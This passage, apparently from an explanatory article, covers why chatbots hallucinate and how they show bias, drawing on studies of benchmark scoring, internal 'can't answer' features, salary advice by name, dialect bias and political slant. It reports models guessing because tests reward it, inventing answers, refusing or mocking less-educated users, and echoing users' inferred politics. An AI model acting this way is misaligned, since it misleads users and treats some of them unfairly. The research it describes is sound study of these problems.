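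Other errors arise without any gap in the training text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. The model received the word in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues list further causes in the earlier version of their paper. Some questions are unlike anything in the training text, and some problems, such as breaking strong encryption, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

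### How tests reward guessing

Post-training removes many of the errors that remain after pretraining, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach a model to decline to answer whenever it lacks the relevant fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer costs three points, the same 20% guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and the model should abstain. In general, with confidence p:

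average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × penalty

The result is above zero only when p is greater than penalty/(penalty + 1). For a penalty of three points, p must be above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 20% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 point | −0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 points | −2.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
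| 9 points | −7.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

AA-Omniscience is unusual in using the one-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up.

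Companies publish these scores, and they also use them during development to choose training data and methods. If two versions of a model know equally much, the one that guesses looks better. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

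The older o4-mini wins by two points on accuracy, while giving almost three times as many false answers.

The calculations prove that guessing raises a chatbot's average score on such tests, but they do not show how much of its guessing the tests cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes in their theory, but ran no experiment to separate the two. The study describes its work as adding to the theory rather than correcting it.

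Human ratings may be another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on these ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If raters prefer a definite deadline to an admission that the chatbot does not know it, better public tests would not remove this incentive to guess. Tests that reward guessing also put cautious models at a disadvantage without preventing companies from building them. As the table above shows, OpenAI trained a model that declined half the questions while most tests still rewarded guessing.

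### A test that states its penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests should deduct marks for errors and state the penalty to the model. Some school exams do the same, and students leave more questions blank when they know they will lose marks for a wrong answer. Without such a rule, a model has no information about whether to give its best guess or answer only when its confidence is high.

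In February 2026 they tried this with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, such as in what years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers first ran the test without mentioning scoring, then with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for an error. The instructions expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining, so with the three-point penalty, "I don't know" earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer.

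The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. With a three-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. Fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were correct, so the models were overconfident even when told the penalty.

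The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a company that cared about accuracy would have had a reason to reject it. When the questions stated a penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score, even when the penalty was zero. In that case, the model was instructed always to guess, and it used the second step to pick the better of its two answers.

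This supports the claim that the choice of scoring can decide whether a safeguard looks worth adopting. It is weaker evidence that new scoring would make chatbots more cautious, because the researchers did not train any models under the new rules. They also point out that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model could learn to decline to answer when a test states a penalty for wrong answers, but still guess when a tenant asks about a deposit.

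### What happens inside the model

The theory treats a model as a test-taker and does not describe how it arrives at a guess. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They traced features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a person. They then strengthened or suppressed particular features to see whether the answer changed.

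When the model continued text as it had learned to in pretraining, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sentence like this normally ends with a sport. When the researchers asked it the same question as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. These seem to be active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features while asking about Batkin. The model stopped apologising and named sports apparently at random, including chess.

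The same process can go wrong without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, calls this a misfire. The model recognises a name, the recognition switches off the default refusal, and the model then has to produce something plausible.

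If other models work similarly, half-familiar subjects may be riskier than unknown ones. A chatbot might decline to describe a housing tribunal that never appeared in its training text, but invent a filing deadline for one whose name appeared often. But the evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues studied a few examples in one model, and their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried. They also had to make large changes to the features to change the answers, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

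Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten smaller models that anyone can download, from five families. They mixed answerable questions with questions that had no definite answer and questions about passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin something like "I don't know". This comparison predicted what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

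A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each building on the results of earlier ones. In all ten models, Nguyen and colleagues found a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total, that strongly influenced whether the model answered or abstained. The components that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining mostly came later, when a strong push towards answering had already built up, and they were often too weak to reverse it. The models did contain information that a question was unanswerable, but it did not always have enough influence on the outcome.

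This seems to conflict with the Anthropic research, in which the model declined by default and recognizing a name switched that default off. But the models differ in size and training, and a question about an obscure person differs from a question that has no answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented deadline where a real one exists. Still, both studies suggest that a model can answer even when its network contains signs that it should decline.

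### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers and journalists have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of models that have only been pretrained, and only if those models are well calibrated. As a counterexample, they describe a program that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, so it can add 3 and 8 or give the chemical symbol for gold, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know".

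The example refutes the strict claim, but hardly anyone would use this program as a chatbot because it avoids errors by answering very few questions. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, finds that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A chatbot that helps with tenancy law, recipes and chemistry homework has to go well beyond its training text.

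OpenAI replies more broadly that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when they are uncertain. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but argues that a model can recognise what it does not know without knowing everything. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has the harder task of judging whether it knows enough to answer.

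A chatbot that declined to answer when it was unsure would still give some false answers. Suppose it answers only when it is more than 75% sure, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated, which may not be true of real chatbots. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, one in five will be wrong. To avoid those errors too, it would have to answer only when nearly certain, and would then decline many questions it would have answered correctly. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but a chatbot that attempts most of what people ask will probably always produce some.

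Web search fills some gaps in a chatbot's knowledge but does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing.

The theory also leaves out an error that matters to the tenant in Leeds. Kalai and colleagues judge an answer only by the question and the reply, and they acknowledge that this misses context the user had in mind but did not mention. In their example, a user asks about phones but means landlines. A chatbot that correctly describes American deposit law to someone in Leeds may have high confidence in its answer, so a rule to abstain when uncertain would not prevent the mistake.

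### What abstention costs

The table shows the effect of the double-check safeguard when the questions did not mention scoring, which gives some idea of the drawbacks of caution. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published, and rounding may have shifted them by about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
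|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The models avoided roughly two to four false answers for every correct one they lost. GPT-5 had the best ratio, losing 7 correct answers in every 100 questions while avoiding 30 false ones. The safeguard also requires more computing, since the model has to answer every question twice and compare the results.

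A more cautious model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer 63% of the same questions when they did not mention scoring. It answered 16% correctly and 21% wrongly. When the instructions told it to guess, it answered 22% correctly and 77% wrongly. Guessing therefore added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones for every 100 questions.

Cruder ways of making a model abstain cause it to refuse more answerable questions. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that favour abstention, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell by about ten percentage points. But the share of answerable questions that they wrongly declined rose by almost as much, from 32% to about 42%. A small additional program, which read the activity of the relevant components and decided whether the model should answer, reduced wrongful refusals to about 13% and made more correct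 decisions overall. The models were too cautious in some cases and too confident in others partly because they made poor use of information they already contained.

How cautious a chatbot should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. The tenant could lose the whole deposit because of a wrong deadline, while someone in a pub quiz would lose a point for a wrong date. The same chatbot has to answer both people, usually without any information about what depends on its answer.

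A chatbot can also be cautious without refusing to answer. It could tell the tenant that a deadline probably applies, that the length depends on the country, and that it needs to know where the flat is before giving a number. This answer keeps most of the useful information and leaves out the part most likely to be false, but it would score zero on a test that accepts only the exact number of days.

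## Bias learned from training data

An answer can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, as when a chatbot gave the tenant in Leeds American law. Bias takes three forms. Uneven accuracy means a chatbot is right more often on some subjects, in some languages or for some people. Unequal treatment means it answers people differently because of the group they seem to belong to, even though the group is irrelevant to the question. Slant means its answers favour one side of a dispute through what they include, omit or stress.

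| Form of bias | Example | Is anything in the answer false? |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven accuracy | A question about a lease gets a correct answer in English and a wrong one in Zulu | Yes, in Zulu |
| Unequal treatment | For the same job, a chatbot tells Sarah to ask for £54,000 and Daniel to ask for £56,000 | Usually not, since both figures may be reasonable |
| Slant | An answer about rent control gives four arguments against it and one in favour | Not necessarily, since all five may be sound |

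Only uneven accuracy overlaps with hallucination. A single false answer in Zulu is a hallucination, and the bias is that Zulu speakers get false answers more often. Wang and Kantarcioglu define a biased answer as one that deviates from the truth, often in favour of a group, culture or ideology. That definition doesn't cover Sarah's case, because there is no true figure for what she should ask for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a wider definition, in which bias can appear through framing or selective evidence "even when individual facts are correct".

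### How bias gets into a model

Bias can start with the choice of training text. The NHS's *What are the current limitations of generative AI tools?*, a guide from the British health service's libraries, says that developers mostly use the open web, which leaves out material behind paywalls and logins. Developers then filter this text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes research showing that automatic filters for quality and abusive language remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text, or fewer than two in every thousand.

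The amount of text in each language matters for the same reason. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of models and found that accuracy rose with the amount of text available in a language. In the languages with the most text, the strongest models were right about 99% of the time before post-training. In languages with little or no text, models scored between 60% and 69%, on a test where random guessing would score 50%. Post-training lowered the scores, especially in the languages with the least text.

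Training on human ratings can add further bias. The models that learn to predict people's preferences are on average 4% less accurate on African American English, and often score it lower, according to research cited by Haq and Saldías. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that ten lines of models answered nearly everyone in Standard English, but that training on preferences made them more likely to match British and Australian spelling than African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. The training therefore favoured some varieties over others, though this does not by itself show that speakers of the less favoured varieties get worse service, since some may prefer a standard reply.

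Post-training also reduces bias, sometimes greatly. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, compared versions from before and after the later part of post-training. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers stress that one pair of answers proves nothing, but across four models and several tasks, the finished versions showed roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping.

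Finally, companies give their models instructions about how to answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms where possible. The company also rewards the model in training for answers that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Instructions can also create a slant, and researchers have made an ordinary chatbot partisan by adding hidden text to each message.

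When a chatbot gives a biased answer, it is usually hard to tell which of these stages caused the bias. Outsiders can measure bias in the answers, but they rarely have access to the training text, the ratings or earlier versions of the model.

### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, researchers send a chatbot two requests that differ in one detail and compare the answers. Social scientists used the method on employers long before anyone applied it to chatbots. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent thousands of fictitious job applications to employers. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

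Suppose a tester asks a chatbot: "I'm interviewing for a job as a marketing manager. What salary should I ask for?" The tester sends the question 100 times under the name Sarah and 100 times under the name Daniel, each time in a new conversation. These invented results show how many answers fell into each range:

| Recommended salary | Answers to Sarah | Answers to Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Under £50,000 | 13 | 7 |
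| £50,000 to £54,999 | 42 | 33 |
| £55,000 to £59,999 | 37 | 44 |
| £60,000 or more | 8 | 16 |
| **Average** | **£54,500** | **£56,000** |

Daniel's average is £1,500 higher. Because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the tester has to check whether chance could explain the gap. If the answers under each name have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of £4,000, the typical chance error in the gap between the two averages is:

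√(4,000² ÷ 100 + 4,000² ÷ 100) ≈ £566

The £1,500 gap is about 2.7 times the typical chance error. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one test in a hundred, so the tester can be fairly confident that the name affects the answers. With only 10 answers per name, the typical chance error would be about £1,800, and a gap of £1,500 could easily be due to chance.

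Sarah, however, sees only one answer. A figure of £54,000 would not look wrong to her, and a friend called Daniel who asked the same question could easily get the same figure. If they compared answers, hers would be higher about 40% of the time, given these averages and this spread. She could then conclude that the chatbot favours women, although it favours men. For the same reason, a user who tests for bias by swapping names needs to repeat the question many times with each name to get a meaningful average.

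### Names, salaries and stereotypes

The gap between Sarah and Daniel is invented, but it resembles gaps that researchers have measured. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. In 6,000 of them, the imaginary candidate stated their gender, and the advice to men was to ask for $2,408 more on average than women. The other 80,000 went to four models and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. Relative to the spread of the answers, the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for Sarah and Daniel.

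The models also recommended different priorities to women and men. When Born and colleagues let them suggest what to negotiate besides salary, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, although the candidates had said nothing about children, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the larger experiment, the models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. These differences closely matched the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a traditional caregiver or a traditional breadwinner.

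An employer can compare its offers to men and women, but a job seeker cannot see the advice other people received. A woman who is told to ask about flexible hours may find the suggestion thoughtful. Born and colleagues tested only English requests about American jobs and did not study whether people follow such advice. Models newer than the four they tested are now in use, so the amounts may have changed.

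A fair test of bias changes only the detail it is meant to measure. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous résumés and wrote twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five older models, including GPT-4o mini, estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was higher for men in every comparison, by between 1% and 2.8%. But the résumés also described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", as people often do. When the researchers used the same adjectives for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where the researchers detected this effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

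Other experiments have found bias in the opposite direction. Keita and colleagues cite one in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men. In another, adding realistic details to a hiring task produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. The direction of a bias can depend on the model, the task and the wording, so a result about salaries cannot be used to predict one about interviews.

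A 2024 OpenAI study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers sounds far more reassuring. Eloundou and colleagues took real requests to ChatGPT and generated answers to each one under different user names. Another language model judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asked for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the name affected which meaning the chatbot chose. In a random sample of requests, fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for story requests, exceeding 2% with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of answers between genders or ethnic groups.

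These low rates are consistent with the salary gaps. A stereotype can't affect the answer to most requests, such as a division sum. The judge also compared only one pair of answers at a time, and a pair such as £54,000 and £56,000 would look harmless, because that kind of bias shows only in the average. The judge was one of OpenAI's own models, and its ratings agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race, so the results on race are less certain.

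### Worse answers for some users

People reveal their background through how they write as well as through their names. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judged people who wrote in African American English and in Standard American English. The models associated fairly positive traits with African Americans when a text mentioned race openly, but when only the dialect suggested race, they associated negative traits and proposed less prestigious jobs. Training had apparently taught the models to avoid openly negative statements about Black people without removing the prejudice.

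Further training has partly reduced dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) gave models tweets with the same meaning in two dialects and measured which stereotypes the models associated with each dialect. Further training reduced the gap for some traits when a model read one tweet at a time. The improvement was less consistent when the model compared two tweets directly, as an employer's program might compare two applicants.

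How a model judges a speaker differs from how well it answers them. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two small models. When a user stated that he was a Black man, the models declined more requests than when he did not. When the request was in African American English or Singlish, they declined fewer, and their answers were slightly closer to a reference text. On politics and religion, though, those answers were more negative in tone. The researchers wrote the dialect themselves, in a single line of instructions, so the results may not hold for people who speak it every day.

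*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an AI agent was less successful at helping American users who spoke African American English than those who spoke Standard American English. Users worked with the agent on retail customer service tasks, and it succeeded in about half the tasks for speakers of Standard American English. The success rate for speakers of African American English was nearly 12 percentage points lower among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points lower among those aged 55 and over. A significant gap between the dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

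Chatbots can also treat users differently according to their education and fluency in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave fewer correct answers to users with little schooling and to non-native English speakers. Claude declined to answer users with both traits almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In some refusals to less educated users, it mocked their English, and in one it said the terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village.

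This differs from the gaps in knowledge that lead a chatbot to guess, because the model gave other users the right answer to the same question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters may have rewarded answers that confirmed what they already believed, or discouraged the model from risking a misleading answer, but their experiment cannot confirm either explanation. Few people introduce themselves with a biography, and the researchers acknowledge that the ones in their experiment contained caricatures. However, chatbots with a memory function can now build a similar description over many conversations. The models tested are more than two years old. OpenAI's study of names from the same year found no such gap in quality, although a name reveals less than a biography that mentions leaving school early.

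Newer tests show both progress and large gaps between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. Closed commercial models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no freely available or specialised medical model exceeded 60%. The best freely available model scored 21.7 points lower in these three languages than in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Someone who asks about a child's fever in Zulu may therefore get much better answers from one chatbot than another, but a test in English would not show which chatbot is better.

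An average over many languages can also hide how much worse a chatbot does in some of them. In *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a test of questions about information-rich images, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80%. But the gap between best and worst languages was 7.8 percentage points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, a major language of southern India, Gemini scored 77% and Kimi 64%.

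The gap between languages is narrowing, at least in translation. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with plenty. The best recent models score about 0.74 on languages with little text. The gap narrowed partly because languages with plenty of text had little room to improve, but a rise from 0.33 to 0.74 would make many unusable translations usable.

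### Political slant

Researchers often measure a model's political slant by giving it a questionnaire. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left on all three. On 500 questions that sharply divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

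The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, and the share fell to between 14% and 43%. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. Without that sentence, most models guessed that the asker was a researcher, pollster or academic, and when asked which answer this person wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from chatbots' general tendency to agree with their users. A conservative who mentions their politics may never see the lean that the questionnaires found.

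The political leaning of a chatbot's answers also depends on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on a Swiss questionnaire for voters and on proposals from Swiss referendums. The models' answers were closest to the positions of the Social Democrats and the Greens on the questionnaire, but shifted towards those of the centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. A model's answers may support a progressive principle in general but oppose a policy based on it when the text sets out costs and counterarguments.

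A score in the centre of a political test can be misleading. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements, in 14 languages, and varied the wording and the answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted with the language and the instructions. Random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that scores there may have no consistent position.

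Companies have begun to test longer written answers, which are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then scored the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
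- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, so users cannot infer from it how often an answer about immigration is slanted.

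Anthropic used a matched-pair test in which the two requests come from opposite political sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Over 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were:

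| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring, which might have favoured Anthropic's models. However, two competitors scored slightly higher, and GPT-5's ratings matched Claude's on 92% of a sample of the same answers. Some models had their usual standing instructions and others had none, so small differences between them mean little.

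Slant can also change over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) cites a study that put political questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. The chatbots' answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a company released a new model. Other models may have a different slant. The evidence on Grok is mixed, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority of models, but another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight.

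### What slanted answers do to opinions

Harrison (2025) describes Stanford research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular chatbots on contentious topics. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, more users trusted them. People can also fail to notice a slant, or notice it and still be influenced.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot about unfamiliar political topics, then divided a city's remaining budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education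 5.0% more and public safety 6.6% less.

The partisan chatbots argued in much the same way as the neutral one, appealing to values, citing authorities and repeating themselves about as often. But they talked about different things. The conservative version stressed safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal version stressed fairness and vulnerable residents. A reader who checked these statements would have found few errors, because a preference for schools over police is not a factual claim.

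Of the people who talked to a partisan chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who did not. The groups were small, so recognising the bias may offer some protection that the experiment could not detect. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after the conversations, and the chatbots' instructions made them far more partisan than ordinary ones. The results show that a biased chatbot can influence people's opinions in a few minutes, but they do not show that everyday chatbots are changing elections.

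### When a difference is not a bias

Suppose Sarah asks what women in marketing earn compared with men. An accurate answer may report a pay gap, and leaving it out would mislead her. The chatbot becomes biased when it uses the average for women to advise Sarah on what salary to ask for, because her name is not evidence of what the job is worth.

Women do on average place more value on flexible hours, but Born and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify the different advice on other terms. They consider it discrimination to apply a group's average to a person who has revealed no preference, even when the average is correct. Preferences also depend on circumstances. Research they cite found that the difference between men and women shrinks when people can see how much family-friendly terms will cost them in later pay. A chatbot could avoid the problem by giving everyone the full list of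 terms and asking which ones matter to them.

Other differences between answers are necessary. Tenants in Leeds and Texas need answers based on different laws, and a pregnant woman may need different advice about a painkiller. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the settings for tone and style "don't change the facts". That is a sensible rule for tone, but a user's situation does change which facts are relevant. Simpler wording may help someone who left school early, as long as the answer is just as accurate.

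Some differences in a chatbot's answers are hard to classify as bias. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. This could be a good suggestion if the user had mentioned missing home cooking, but a name alone is poor evidence of what someone wants to eat. A matched-pair test can detect such a difference, but people still have to decide whether the detail should have affected the answer.

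It is harder still to separate slant from evidence. In September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to score 40 actions by recent American presidents, twice a day for 30 days. The scale ran from −5 to +5 and measured the long-term effect on the country. The instructions told the chatbots to rely on evidence and to judge each action separately from the administration behind it. The average scores were:

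| Administration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Obama | +2.65 |
| Biden | +2.04 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

All five versions put the administrations in this order, and pairs of versions disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. A supporter of the Democrats might take this agreement as a sign that the evidence is clear. A supporter of Trump might answer that the chatbots learned from similar newspapers and universities, and so share the same slant. The scores fit both explanations. They also depend on predictions about policies that were less than two years old, and on a list of actions that Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, helped to choose. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by describing the same policy twice, changing only the president's party, and checking whether the score changes.

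### Can any chatbot be neutral?

Some critics argue that no chatbot can be neutral, however carefully a company trains it. The argument has four premises:

1. On a disputed question, a chatbot has to choose which facts to give, in what order and in which words.
2. Those choices make one side look stronger.
3. No neutral standard exists for making them.
4. Declining to answer also favours one side.

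The first premise is hard to deny, because an answer about rent control cannot include every study, and the same law can be called "tenant protection" or "price control".

Many questions about values have no correct answer, but some political questions do. Participants in the budget experiment also asked how many American states offer covenant marriages, which are harder to dissolve than ordinary ones, and that question has a correct answer. An accurate answer can help one side because the facts support it. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on two topics that liberals usually support. This could be evidence of a hidden slant, but people may also have found the proposals more appealing once they understood them.

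The dispute is mainly about the third premise. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* lists conditions for a neutral article, such as presenting all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". But "proportionally" could refer to the share of experts who hold a view, the share of voters who hold it, or the strength of the evidence for it. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would make settled science look contentious, which the NHS guide calls false balance. The political centre is also a poor standard because, as Debevc and colleagues point out, it differs from one society to another.

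A defender of neutrality can reply that factual claims and value judgements need different standards. The chatbot should follow the evidence on how rent control affects housing supply, and set out the main views on whether lower rents for current tenants are worth that effect. This approach handles most questions, but people will still dispute which factual claims are settled, and whoever decides that for a chatbot will sometimes favour one side.

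A chatbot that refuses to discuss a proposed law doesn't help people who want to understand the case for change, so it may favour the existing law. OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of bias for this kind of reason. But a chatbot that only declines to give its own opinion doesn't favour any side, and it can still explain each side's case in terms its supporters would accept, as Anthropic asks Claude to do.

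The argument therefore shows that chatbots cannot be perfectly neutral on disputed questions of value, but it does not show that they are all equally slanted or that companies cannot reduce the slant. A model that gives similar help to both sides in 97% of pairs is more even-handed than one that does so in 66%, whatever the right standard is for a single answer. But that comparison depends on which sides the testers chose. Anthropic used mainly American disputes, so a high score does not show that a chatbot would treat landlords and tenants evenly in a British argument about rent control.

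## Whether a chatbot knows what it knows

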